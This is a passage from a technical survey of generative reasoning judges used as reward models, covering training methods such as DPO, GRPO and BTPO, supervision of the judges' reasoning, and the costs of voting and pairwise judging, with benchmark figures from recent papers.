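| DPO on the judge's own traces | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Training with STaR barely changed the judge's performance. A likely reason is that successful and failed reasoning traces share most of their text, so copying the successful ones mainly teaches the judge to write what it already writes. DPO compares a successful trace with a failed one, which emphasizes the differences between them.

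The gap was wider for judges trained on UltraInteract's reasoning problems. The DPO judge scored 90.2% on held-out pairs, a little behind the models that gave a verdict without reasoning. On RewardBench's reasoning category, it scored 87.2%, about 16 points more than the best verdict-token model. It did somewhat worse than the prompted judge on the other categories, scoring 75.0% against 78.0%.

The verdict-token model and the DPO judge both process the two responses together, but the DPO judge also generates a reasoning trace and is trained with a different objective. Comparing them gives decent evidence about the effect of reasoning, but each reasoning judge's score comes from a majority vote over 32 sampled traces. After training on UltraFeedback, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than the DPO judge's 3.0-point lead over the verdict-token model, so that lead might vanish with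 a single trace. Voting added only 4.9 points after training on UltraInteract, too little to account for the DPO judge's 16-point lead.

### Rewarding the right verdict

GRPO trains the judge as a policy. For each pair, the judge samples a group of traces, a program rewards each trace by checking its verdict against the label, and the optimizer makes traces with above-average rewards more likely. DPO in the form above trains on a stored batch of traces, whereas GRPO samples new ones as the judge changes.

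In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate 8,700 explanations from OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. They prompted the judge to classify each request as chat or reasoning. For a chat request, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. For a reasoning problem, it works out its own solution before looking for errors in the two responses.

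Their ablation on the 32-billion-parameter model adds these ingredients one at a time. The untrained model scored 85.8% on RewardBench, and GRPO alone raised that to 89.5%. Asking for criteria as well raised it to 90.1%, sorting the requests to 90.8%, and imitation before GRPO to 91.4%. Reinforcement learning alone thus produced about two-thirds of the total gain, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient. The 0.6 points from imitation are close to sampling error on a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs. Imitation may matter more for stability. In a 14B run without it, the traces grew steadily longer and then the reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

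A second ablation in *RM-R1* comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of the 32B model on about 9,000 verdicts alone and another on the same verdicts with explanations.

| Training of the 32B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Explanations and verdicts, same pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
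| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Imitation, then GRPO, all pairs | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The reasoning trace made almost no difference on RewardBench. It helped on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect small content errors regardless of style, and helped most on RMB. Some of the benefit may come from knowledge in o3's and Claude's explanations that a bare label doesn't carry. The experiment compares two generative judges, and the scalar models in *RM-R1* are off-the-shelf models with different bases and training data, so its lead over them is weak evidence about scalar layers.

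*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops both the borrowed explanations and the human labels. It uses 22,000 pairs built so that the worse response is already known. For 17,000 everyday requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer became the rejected response. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected response was one with a wrong final answer. The basic reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 otherwise. In GRPO this is equivalent to RM-R1's 1 and −1, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale and zero point.

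A stricter version rewards the judge only when it picks the right response with the pair shown in both orders. A judge that always answers "A" gets the basic reward half the time but never gets the stricter one. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that reads one response and writes a score from 0 to 10. It has no individual scores to learn from, so it scores the two responses in a pair separately and gets a reward when it gives the better one a higher score.

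*J1* offers a fairly direct test of GRPO against DPO, because an earlier judge called EvalPlanner had learned from the same 22,000 pairs with two rounds of DPO. On Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a large benchmark, the GRPO judge scored 59.8% against EvalPlanner's 54.1% at 8B, and 69.6% against 67.9% at 70B. The untrained 8B Llama model scored 55.5%, slightly better than the 8B EvalPlanner. On RewardBench, however, the 70B EvalPlanner was half a point ahead.

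Training improved the 70B judge much more on one half of PPE than on the other. On pairs with a checkable answer, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. On pairs where people had picked the response they liked, it rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. A scalar model with 27 billion parameters, from the developers of the generative judge DeepSeek-GRM, did better on those human choices, at 68.3%. The judge's small gain on human choices is not so surprising, because its training pairs contain only manufactured mistakes. But it suggests that the same training may help less with images or voices, where much of the judgement is a matter of taste.

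### The right verdict for the wrong reason

If a judge is rewarded only for its verdict, it is rewarded whenever the verdict is correct, even if the reasoning is poor. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the idea of playing in advance. An expert preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, broke the limit and used hashtags, though B had missed the "in advance" idea. OpenAI's o3 chose B and identified three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but identified none of them, citing instead the emoji, the clear labels and B's description of itself as under 100 characters.

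Suppose a judge in training samples four traces for this pair:

1. A breaks the character limit, so B is better.
2. B has livelier emoji, so B is better.
3. A has catchier hashtags, so A is better.
4. A is longer and more detailed, so A is better.

The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. GRPO applies a trace's advantage to every token in it, so the update reinforces the remark about emoji as much as the check of the character limit.

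When a judge is rewarded for matching the label, it keeps using bad reasons that correlate with the label, such as length or tidy formatting, because they earn a positive reward on average. Bad reasons that are unrelated to the label do limited harm. If emoji point to the right answer on one pair and the wrong one on the next, the updates roughly cancel.

RM-R1's showcase example has a mild form of this problem. Asked to compare two lists of sickle-cell symptoms, the fully trained judge gives accuracy the most weight and rejects the same response that people did, which earns it full reward. One of its reasons is that "vision loss" isn't typical of the disease. But retinal damage is a well-known complication of sickle-cell disease and can cause loss of sight, so this reason is doubtful at best.

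Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tried to measure how often judges reach the right verdict for flawed reasons. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's main criticisms with the annotator's. Among correct verdicts, the share with flawed criticisms was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, the same models rarely reached a right answer through faulty steps. The HelpSteer3 percentages are probably somewhat too high, because a judge can find a sound reason that the annotator didn't write down.

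Training on verdicts can also make the reasoning worse while accuracy improves. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, had judges write a list of criteria, a local verdict on each criterion, and a final verdict. After imitation training, the judge's final verdicts were right 72.8% of the time on HelpSteer3, and its local verdicts 58.6% of the time. GRPO that rewarded only the final verdict raised final-verdict accuracy to 74.9% but lowered local-verdict accuracy to 54.3%. The judge had apparently learned to adjust its local verdicts to favour the response it was going to pick.

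### Supervising the reasons

Several groups have responded by rewarding the reasoning trace separately, and they take their standards for good reasoning from different sources.

RM-NLHF, the method of Wang and colleagues in the HelpSteer3 study above, uses the annotators' explanations. Its reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right}\end{cases}$$

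where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the judge's main criticisms overlap enough with the human ones, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. They needed the human text because language models proved poor at spotting bad criticisms unaided. On 49 hand-checked cases, GPT-5 mini was right about half the time when asked directly whether a criticism was sound, but 86% of the time when it compared the main points with the annotator's.

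Most preference datasets don't include explanations. For pairs without them, a second, scalar model predicts the reward from the generative judge's written reasoning. Its training continues throughout the run because the judge's writing changes.

STEP-GRM, from Chen, Zhao and colleagues, checks each local verdict with a separate small model called a probe. The probe receives the two responses and one criterion but not the final verdict, so the final verdict can't influence its output. The extra reward is the share of the judge's local verdicts that match the probe's, so a judge that matches the probe on three criteria out of four gets 0.75.

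A second signal, for the choice of criteria, favours words in the judge's trace that become more probable when a good reference list of criteria is added to the prompt. After training, the judge works without the list or the probe. A trained 4B probe was more useful than an untrained 32B one, so the probe's usefulness seems to depend more on training for this narrow task than on size.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, start from the observation that a preference usually turns on a few differences between two particular responses. Their judge first lists the differences and marks each as material or immaterial, then derives criteria from the material ones, and only then evaluates. To make training examples, they had a large model write the criteria from the list of differences with the responses hidden, so that it couldn't invent criteria to suit a favourite. The GRPO reward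 multiplies two quantities, a 1 or 0 for the verdict and the degree to which the judge's points match a reference list:

$$R=R_{\text{out}}\times R_{\text{align}}$$

To discourage padding, each point can match only one reference item, and points beyond the length of the reference list don't count. Without that limit, the judge went from listing about three differences per pair to listing eight.

Adding and multiplying have different effects on the lucky trace. Take the four traces from the advertising example, set $\lambda$ to 1, and suppose that only the trace about the character limit matches the reference reasons. The advantages become:

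| Trace | Verdict reward only | RM-NLHF | RightDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, good reason | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Right verdict, poor reason | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.58 |
| Wrong verdict (each of two) | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

RM-NLHF still reinforces the emoji trace slightly, while RightDiff treats it as a complete failure. The harsher rule removes the flaw in this example, but it relies more on the reference list, because it also fails a trace whose valid reason is missing from the list. Both methods can also separate good reasoning from bad when all four traces reach the right verdict. A plain verdict reward would be the same for each of those traces, so the judge would learn nothing.

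All three methods raised accuracy over an otherwise similar judge trained with a verdict reward alone.

| Method | Tests | Verdict reward only | With supervised reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, 7B | Mean of seven test sets | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| STEP-GRM, 4B | Mean of RewardBench and RM-Bench | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| RightDiff, 8B | Mean of RewardBench and RM-Bench | 78.6% | 81.1% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% for RM-NLHF, which would be a gain of 3.2 points, but the seven results in their own table average 63.4%, a gain of about 1.9. They also report that rewarding good criticisms even when the verdict is wrong does substantial damage, but with the corrected average the drop is only 0.6 points. STEP-GRM rewards correct local verdicts regardless of the final verdict and still improves.

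The reasoning improved much more than the accuracy. STEP-GRM's local verdicts were right 65.8% of the time on HelpSteer3, compared with 54.3% after training on verdicts alone. RightDiff cut the share of right verdicts without matching evidence from 22.5% to 4.6%, though it was trained on nearly the same measure. Wang and colleagues, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, also multiplied a reward for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched human ones, and report larger accuracy gains of 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs. The share of human reasons that their judge recovered rose from 25% to 37%.

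The modest accuracy gains make sense if shortcuts usually work on benchmark pairs. Better reasons should matter more when training a policy can exploit the judge's weak points. RM-NLHF provides some evidence for this. A policy trained with the supervised judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only judge, lost 39% and tied the rest, and it wrote shorter answers.

### Reasoning judges and scalar models of similar size

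The RM-NLHF results also include a claim about size. Scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, while generative ones gained more from growing. The averages over the seven test sets support this on their face:

| Kind | 7–8B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 65.7%, 67.7%, 68.7% | – | 71.8% |
| Generative, trained | 57.6%, 59.0%, 63.4% | 70.1%, 70.4%, 73.0% | – |

However, the scalar and generative models in this comparison differ in more than type. The scalar models are downloads from several developers, built on Llama and trained on different data. The generative ones are built on Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The best 8B scalar model and the 70B one also come from different teams, so the gap of about 3 points between them can't be attributed to size alone.

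Much of the difference in judges' scores comes from their base models. With no training as judges, the 7B Qwen model scored 52.1% and the 32B model 66.7%, a gap of 14.6 points. RM-NLHF training narrowed the gap to 9.5 points, so the larger generative judges are better mainly because they started out better. An 8B Llama model, also without judge training, scored 57.6%, which is 5.5 points above the 7B Qwen model. This suggests that the choice of base model also accounts for part of the scalar models' lead.

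Feng and colleagues matched the small-model comparison by training each kind of judge from the same base model on the same pairs, with no imitation stage and no voting. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the accuracies were as follows, in per cent.

| Judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Verdict token, pairwise, no reasoning | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
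| Reasoning, pairwise, GRPO | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, one response at a time, GRPO | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning, one response at a time, BTPO | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

The scalar model beat both GRPO judges on every test, and the result was the same for the other three base models, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The mathematics scores are so low that poor judgement is probably not the only cause. Small models often fail to write their verdict in the required format, and Feng and colleagues raised any score below 50% to 50%. They also tested the released 7B RM-R1, whose training included imitation, and it scored only 55.0% on their mathematics pairs. Yet Chen, Zhao and colleagues report 86.7% for the same judge on RewardBench's reasoning category. The results are fair evidence that GRPO can fail on small judges without preparation, but weaker evidence of how well such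 judges do when the training works.

The last row is Feng and colleagues' own method, Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO). The judge reads one response, writes a trace, and gives a probability of "yes" to a question about the response's quality. With $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the average probability of "yes" over sampled traces for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is the Bradley-Terry one with $\log p$ as the score:

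$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_r},\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}=-\frac{p_r}{p_c+p_r}\big(\nabla\log p_c-\nabla\log p_r\big)$$

Each trace is weighted in proportion to the probability of "yes" after it. If four traces about the chosen response lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their weights are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Traces about the rejected response are weighted the same way, but training makes them less likely.

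The fraction in front of the gradient is large when the judge ranks the pair in the wrong order. GRPO does nearly the opposite on hard pairs, because when every trace in a group fails, the rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from them. When Feng and colleagues removed the fraction from a 3B judge's training, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 81.6% to 62.1%.

BTPO beat the scalar model on all three test sets with all four base models. Both read one response at a time and use a Bradley-Terry loss, so they differ in the trace, the verdict token and the question in the prompt. This matched comparison is better evidence that reasoning helps than most of the benchmark tables, although it covers only text, models of up to 8 billion parameters, and test pairs similar to those used in training.

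## Running the judge: sampling, voting and cost

Every judge has to read the output it rates, but a reasoning judge also has to write, which is much slower. A network can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, but when writing it needs a separate pass for each token, because each depends on the ones before it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, timed judging with and without reasoning on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Choosing between two responses took 0.117 seconds in a single pass and 27 seconds with reasoning first, about 230 times as long.

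### Averaging and voting

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. A generative judge can therefore write a different trace each time it runs, and some traces catch mistakes that others miss. Zhang and colleagues made use of this in the reasoning version of their mathematics verifier. It writes $K$ traces about the same solution, normally 32, and its score is the average probability of "Yes" after them:

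$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,t_i,I)$$

In one test problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it, and 90 minutes editing it. The question is what percentage of her time she spent editing. The proposed solution divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gave 12%, when the right answer is 20%. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.84. The generative verifier's scores averaged 0.25 across its traces, so it rejected the solution on balance, though not every trace scored it zero.

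A pairwise judge can take a majority vote instead. If each trace has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict on some pair, a vote among three is right 78% of the time, and a vote among five 84%. If the chance is only 40%, the same votes are right 35% and 32% of the time. Voting makes the judge return its usual verdict more often, whether or not that verdict is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly warns that voting over answers fails when many samples contain the same misconception.

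Sampling repeatedly can't help a scalar model, because it returns the same score every time. It also can't help a judge that writes only a verdict token, because 32 samples would give a rough estimate of the verdict probabilities that the judge has already computed exactly.

Most of the improvement reported in *Generative Verifiers* comes from having several solutions to choose from. On abstract algebra questions, the model that wrote the solutions was right 37.9% of the time with one attempt. When the generative verifier used reasoning to choose among 32 attempts, accuracy rose to 53.5%. A scalar verifier choosing among the same attempts reached 50.0%, so the generative verifier's advantage accounts for 3.5 of the 15.6 points gained. On elementary mathematics, the generative verifier led by half a point. Both verifiers were trained only on grade-school problems, and the generative verifier's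 lead grew with the difficulty of the test, which suggests that reasoning helped most on unfamiliar material.

### DeepSeek-GRM

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, designed a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to benefit from repeated sampling. It has 27 billion parameters and reads a request with any number of responses. It first writes principles, meaning the criteria that matter for this request, then critiques the responses and gives each one an integer score from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call it pointwise because every response gets its own score, but it normally reads the responses together, so it can compare them as a pairwise judge does.

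A judge's accuracy depends on the principles it uses. Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, scored 59.1% on RewardBench's hard chat pairs without any principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with a filtered set from GPT-4o. The filter kept the principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict on the same pair, so the 68.0% may partly reflect hints about the answer.

In the first of two training stages, a larger model judged each item three times. The researchers discarded its wrong judgements, along with any item it got right all three times, which they considered too easy. For some items they told the model which response was best, but it then sometimes wrote judgements without real analysis, especially on reasoning problems. The 27B judge learned to imitate the remaining 186,000 judgements, which were mixed with about a million general instruction examples.

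The second stage was GRPO on 237,000 items. When there were several responses, the reward was 1 if the best one scored strictly higher than every other response and −1 otherwise. This stage raised average accuracy by 1.1 points. Removing the principles lowered it by 2.4 points.

DeepSeek-GRM votes by judging the same responses several times and adding up the scores. Eight rounds turn a scale of 1 to 10 into one of 8 to 80, so two responses that tie at 7 in one round might finish with 57 and 53. The researchers also trained a filter that predicts whether each judgement is correct. With the filter, only the better-rated half of the judgements count towards the total. The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE.

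| Judgements sampled | All scores summed | Better-rated half summed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain from voting comes from the first eight samples. Comparing voting with a single randomly sampled judgement also overstates the gain, because random sampling makes a single judgement worse. When DeepSeek-GRM always writes its most probable token, one judgement scores 69.9%. Voting over 32 samples scores 1.1 points higher than that, and the filter adds another 1.8.

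The filter is a scalar reward model. Keeping only the judgement it rates highest gives 71.5%, slightly better than adding up all 32. A scalar layer helps less when it has to produce the final score. Liu and colleagues also trained a hybrid reward model in the style of Critique-out-Loud, and using eight samples improved it by only 0.3 points. Its critiques varied from sample to sample, but the scores it produced from them hardly changed.

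They trained an ordinary scalar model too, with the same base model and all the training data that suited its format.

| Test | Scalar | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| PPE, human choices | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

The scalar model beats DeepSeek-GRM on both halves of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM uses 32 filtered judgements. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scalar model picks up hidden features of reasoning problems, while a generative judge must be able to work through them. DeepSeek-GRM's higher average therefore depends on the choice of benchmarks, and much of its advantage comes from its large lead on RMB.

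Liu and colleagues also report that the 27B judge with 32 votes did about as well on RewardBench as a 671B version. However, the larger version had no reinforcement learning and learned from only 50,000 judgements, so this is weak evidence that sampling can replace a larger model.

### What pairwise judging costs

Suppose a pairwise judge's log-odds for output A should be 0.4, a 60% chance that A is better, but position bias adds 0.6 to the log-odds of whichever output comes first. With A first, A's log-odds are 1.0 and the judge gives it a 73% chance. With B first, A's log-odds are −0.2 and its chance is 45%, so the verdict flips. Averaging A's log-odds over the two orders gives 0.4 again.

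The remedy removes the bias completely only if the bias is the same size in both orders, and it doubles the number of judgements. If the judge's verdict already comes from a vote over several samples, varying the order of the outputs between samples avoids the extra judgements. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the responses before each round.

Pairwise verdicts can also form cycles, even if the judge has no cyclic preferences. If the true order of three outputs is A, B, C, and the judge gets each pair right 80% of the time, independently, its three verdicts will form a cycle 16% of the time. Each output then has one win, so the three comparisons don't identify a best output.

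The number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ outputs, adds the most compute. For 100 candidates that is 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 if each pair is judged in both orders. A developer who wants only the best output can run a knockout tournament with 99 comparisons, though a good output can be eliminated early by chance. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output, so finding only the winner isn't enough. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, describe a method that needs fewer comparisons because it compares each output with one reference candidate. They point out that earlier work did not measure how much accuracy this loses.

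An example with 64 candidates shows how much the methods differ. It assumes 200 tokens for the request and instructions, 400 for each candidate, and 500 for each reasoning trace. A pairwise judge therefore processes 1,000 input tokens per comparison, close to the average of 1,006 that Wu and colleagues recorded on RM-Bench. When a judge generates eight traces about one candidate, it processes the input once and reuses the result for every trace.

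| Method | Judgements | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64 | 38,400 | 0 |
| Pointwise generative, one trace | 64 | 38,400 | 32,000 |
| Pointwise generative, eight traces | 512 | 38,400 | 256,000 |
| Pairwise generative, knockout | 63 | 63,000 | 31,500 |
| Pairwise generative, every pair | 2,016 | 2,016,000 | 1,008,000 |
| Pairwise generative, every pair in both orders | 4,032 | 4,032,000 | 2,016,000 |

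Judging every pair of 64 candidates in both orders takes 4,032 comparisons and generates 63 times as many tokens as judging each candidate once. Wu and colleagues measured 25 seconds for one reasoned comparison on RM-Bench. At that speed, a GPU running one comparison at a time would need 28 hours. Real systems run many comparisons at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

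### A pointwise judge trained on pairs

IRPM is a pointwise judge trained on preference pairs, like the pointwise version of J1. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques of each response without seeing the other response, and ends each critique with a score. A critique of the preferred response gets a reward of 1 if its score is above the rejected response's average, and −1 if not. A critique of the rejected response gets 1 if its score is below the preferred response's average. GRPO then compares each critique's reward with those of the other critiques of the same response.

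Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 8, 7 and 5, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 5 and 4. The averages are 7 and 5.5. The trace that gave the preferred response a 5 earns −1, as does the one that gave the rejected response a 7. The other six earn 1.

Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge for the size of the gap between scores, using the Bradley-Terry probability, but training collapsed. Widening the gap raised the reward even when the scores were already in the right order, so the gap kept growing.

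Trained on the same 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, Qwen3-32B averaged 71.6% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench as a scalar model, 77.1% as IRPM, and 77.7% as a pairwise generative judge. The scalar model and IRPM both read one response at a time, so direct comparison can't explain the 5.5-point gap between them. IRPM writes a critique before scoring, and the two also differ in the form of the score and the training objective. An 8B version of IRPM lost 2.4 points when it gave a score without a critique, so the critique may account for a bit under half of the gap.

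IRPM and the pairwise judge differed more on individual benchmarks than on average. The pairwise judge scored higher on RM-Bench (84.3% to 79.6%), while IRPM scored higher on JudgeBench (74.6% to 71.1%). JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so IRPM's lead is less certain than the pairwise judge's.

Voting helped IRPM more than it helped DeepSeek-GRM. Averaging two scores per response raised the 32B judge's accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 79.6%, and averaging eight raised it to 81.4%. But much of this gain probably came from breaking ties, since averaging produces a finer scale. Ties fell from 8.2% of pairs with one score per response to 0.47% with eight. Ties seem to count as errors here, since an untrained Llama judge scored well below 50% on the same tests. If so, breaking those ties at random would have added nearly 4 points, almost the whole gain of 4.2.

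A developer can get a finer scale without more samples by using the probability of each possible score instead of the single score the judge writes. Liu and colleagues applied a similar idea to a pairwise judge, weighting each vote by the probability of its verdict token. Eight weighted votes improved the judge by 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for eight plain votes.

### Reasoning only about the hard cases

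Wu and colleagues reduce computation by having the judge reason only when its confidence is low. They first train the model to answer "A" or "B" as its first token, then use GRPO to train it to reason whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. At run time, the judge always makes the quick choice first. The system adds "tie" only if two measures of confidence are both low: the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B", and a measure that falls as unrelated tokens receive more probability.

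The 8B judge averaged 77.6% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench with quick choices alone, and 84.2% when it always reasoned. When it skipped the reasoning only on easy choices, it averaged 84.3% and used 22.5% fewer tokens than when it always reasoned. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where few choices were easy enough to skip the reasoning.

On RM-Bench, reasoning would have corrected 952 of the quick mistakes, and the system sent 906 of those cases on for reasoning. It missed the other 46 because the judge was confident in its wrong quick answer. In another 331 cases, the quick choice was right and the reasoned one wrong. The researchers calculate that always picking the better mode would give 92.2%, compared with the system's 87.9%. That ceiling is too high because it includes lucky guesses. By the same method, making two random guesses at each two-way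 choice and counting the better one would score 75%.

The second confidence measure may not be worth adding. When the judge used only the gap between "A" and "B", it saved an average of 41% of tokens across the three benchmarks and lost 0.14 points of accuracy compared with always reasoning. Wu and colleagues prefer the stricter rule, which uses both measures, because it stays closer to the accuracy of always reasoning on RewardBench and RM-Bench. But a developer with many outputs to judge could reasonably choose the single test because it uses fewer tokens.

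More preference data can also make up for a lack of reasoning. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on a Qwen3 model of the same size, averaged 83.2% on these benchmarks in a single pass. According to Wu and colleagues, it was trained on 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many pairs as their own judge. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a generative verifier that checks solutions step by step in long traces. Trained on 8,000 labelled steps, it beat scalar verifiers trained on about a hundred times as many labels by up to 8 points. A reasoning judge thus needs fewer labels, but generating the reasoning adds to the cost of every run.

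### More answers or better checking

The computation a judge uses could instead go into generating more answers. Zhang and colleagues report that their reasoning verifier needed 6.4 times fewer solutions than a scalar verifier to reach the same result on competition mathematics, or 5 instead of 32. But the reasoning verifier writes 32 traces per solution, so checking those 5 solutions takes 160 traces.

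Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted both kinds of work. Their baseline was self-consistency, which uses no judge at all. The model solves a problem many times and the most common final answer wins. If one check costs $\lambda$ times as much as one solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost

$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

in units of one solution. Their trained verifier's checks could run to twice the length of a solution, so $\lambda$ was 2, and a solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 unchecked ones.

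Measured that way, self-consistency performed better when computation was limited. With Llama 3.1 8B as both solver and verifier, generative checking needed 8 times as much computation to match self-consistency, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. The test had only 128 problems, but the pattern also held for larger models, for a model trained to reason at length, and for science questions. Checking helped more on hard problems. On a harder competition set, it almost doubled the success rate but used 256 times as much computation.

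Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget, $C$, between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

A scalar verifier takes very little compute to run. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that scoring 32 solutions with a scalar verifier added 2% to the compute used to generate them. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a generative verifier, added about 155%. Much of that difference comes from size, since Heimdall has 32 billion parameters and the scalar model has 1.5 billion. Per parameter, the generative checks still took roughly four times as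 much compute.

On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, picking the solution that the scalar verifier scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy, worse than the 66.6% from self-consistency. When Montgomery and colleagues instead weighted each solution's vote by its score, accuracy rose to 68.8%. This weighted voting beat generative verification until the compute budget reached roughly the amount needed to generate 35 solutions. Above that, extra solutions helped little and generative verification was more accurate.

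Two papers look for better ways to combine generation and verification. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) has the system repeatedly choose between generating another candidate and verifying one it already has. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a verifier to choose among candidate steps while the model is still solving the problem, then takes a vote over the finished solutions. With a fixed budget of 36, the number of solutions times the number of candidates per step, 6 or 9 solutions usually worked best, which favours a mixture over either extreme. But the budget counts candidates, not tokens, so the result doesn't address Singhi and colleagues' objection to judges that write long traces.

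The objection also applies only to tasks where separate attempts can arrive at the same answer. Thirty-two solutions to an equation may agree on 42, but 32 pictures of a lighthouse will all be different, so there is no majority to choose. Extra pictures are useful only if there is a way to pick the best one, so a developer working with images has to pay for some kind of judge.

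## Using a generative judge as the reward in reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence for generative judges comes from their accuracy on static benchmarks, which imperfectly predicts how well a judge trains a policy. Two 2026 studies trained text policies with rewards from reasoning judges and reached opposite conclusions about those judges.

### From verdicts to numbers

GRPO needs a numeric reward for every output, but a pairwise judge only returns "A" or "B". The usual conversion, as in GRAM, is to use the probability that the output beats a reference response as the reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this conversion wastes much of what a reasoning judge has learned.

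However, the verdict probability collapses towards 0 or 1 after a reasoning trace. Once a judge has written "A breaks the character limit, so B is better", its next token is almost certain. A different trace might still have led to a different verdict. That uncertainty is in $\pi(t\mid c)$, the distribution over traces, but the reward uses only $\pi(v\mid t,c)$, the probability of the verdict after one particular trace. Wang and colleagues measured the collapse in a pointwise judge trained on HelpSteer3. After a trace, 42.3% of its probabilities were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9, and only 11.7% were in between.

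If four outputs get probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, GRPO turns these into advantages of 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73. Training pushes the policy away from the fourth output but barely separates the other three, even if one of them is much better. If the fourth probability were 0.96, the advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even though differences of 0.01 in probability may come only from the wording of the traces.

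The researchers trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the same 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3. The generative model also learned from the annotators' written explanations, so the two models differed in training information as well as in the verdict token, the trace and the pairwise input. The generative model clearly beat the scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama policies trained with the two models as rewards scored almost the same on AlpacaEval2, at 31.4% and 30.5%. AlpacaEval2 uses a language model to compare answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed GPT-4 model.

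Collapsed probabilities are only part of the explanation. Having the judge give its verdict without a trace should prevent the collapse, but it raised the policy's score by only one point, and with 8B judges the score fell by 0.7 points. Removing the trace may also have made the judge less accurate, which could have offset the benefit of preventing the collapse.

### Counting wins

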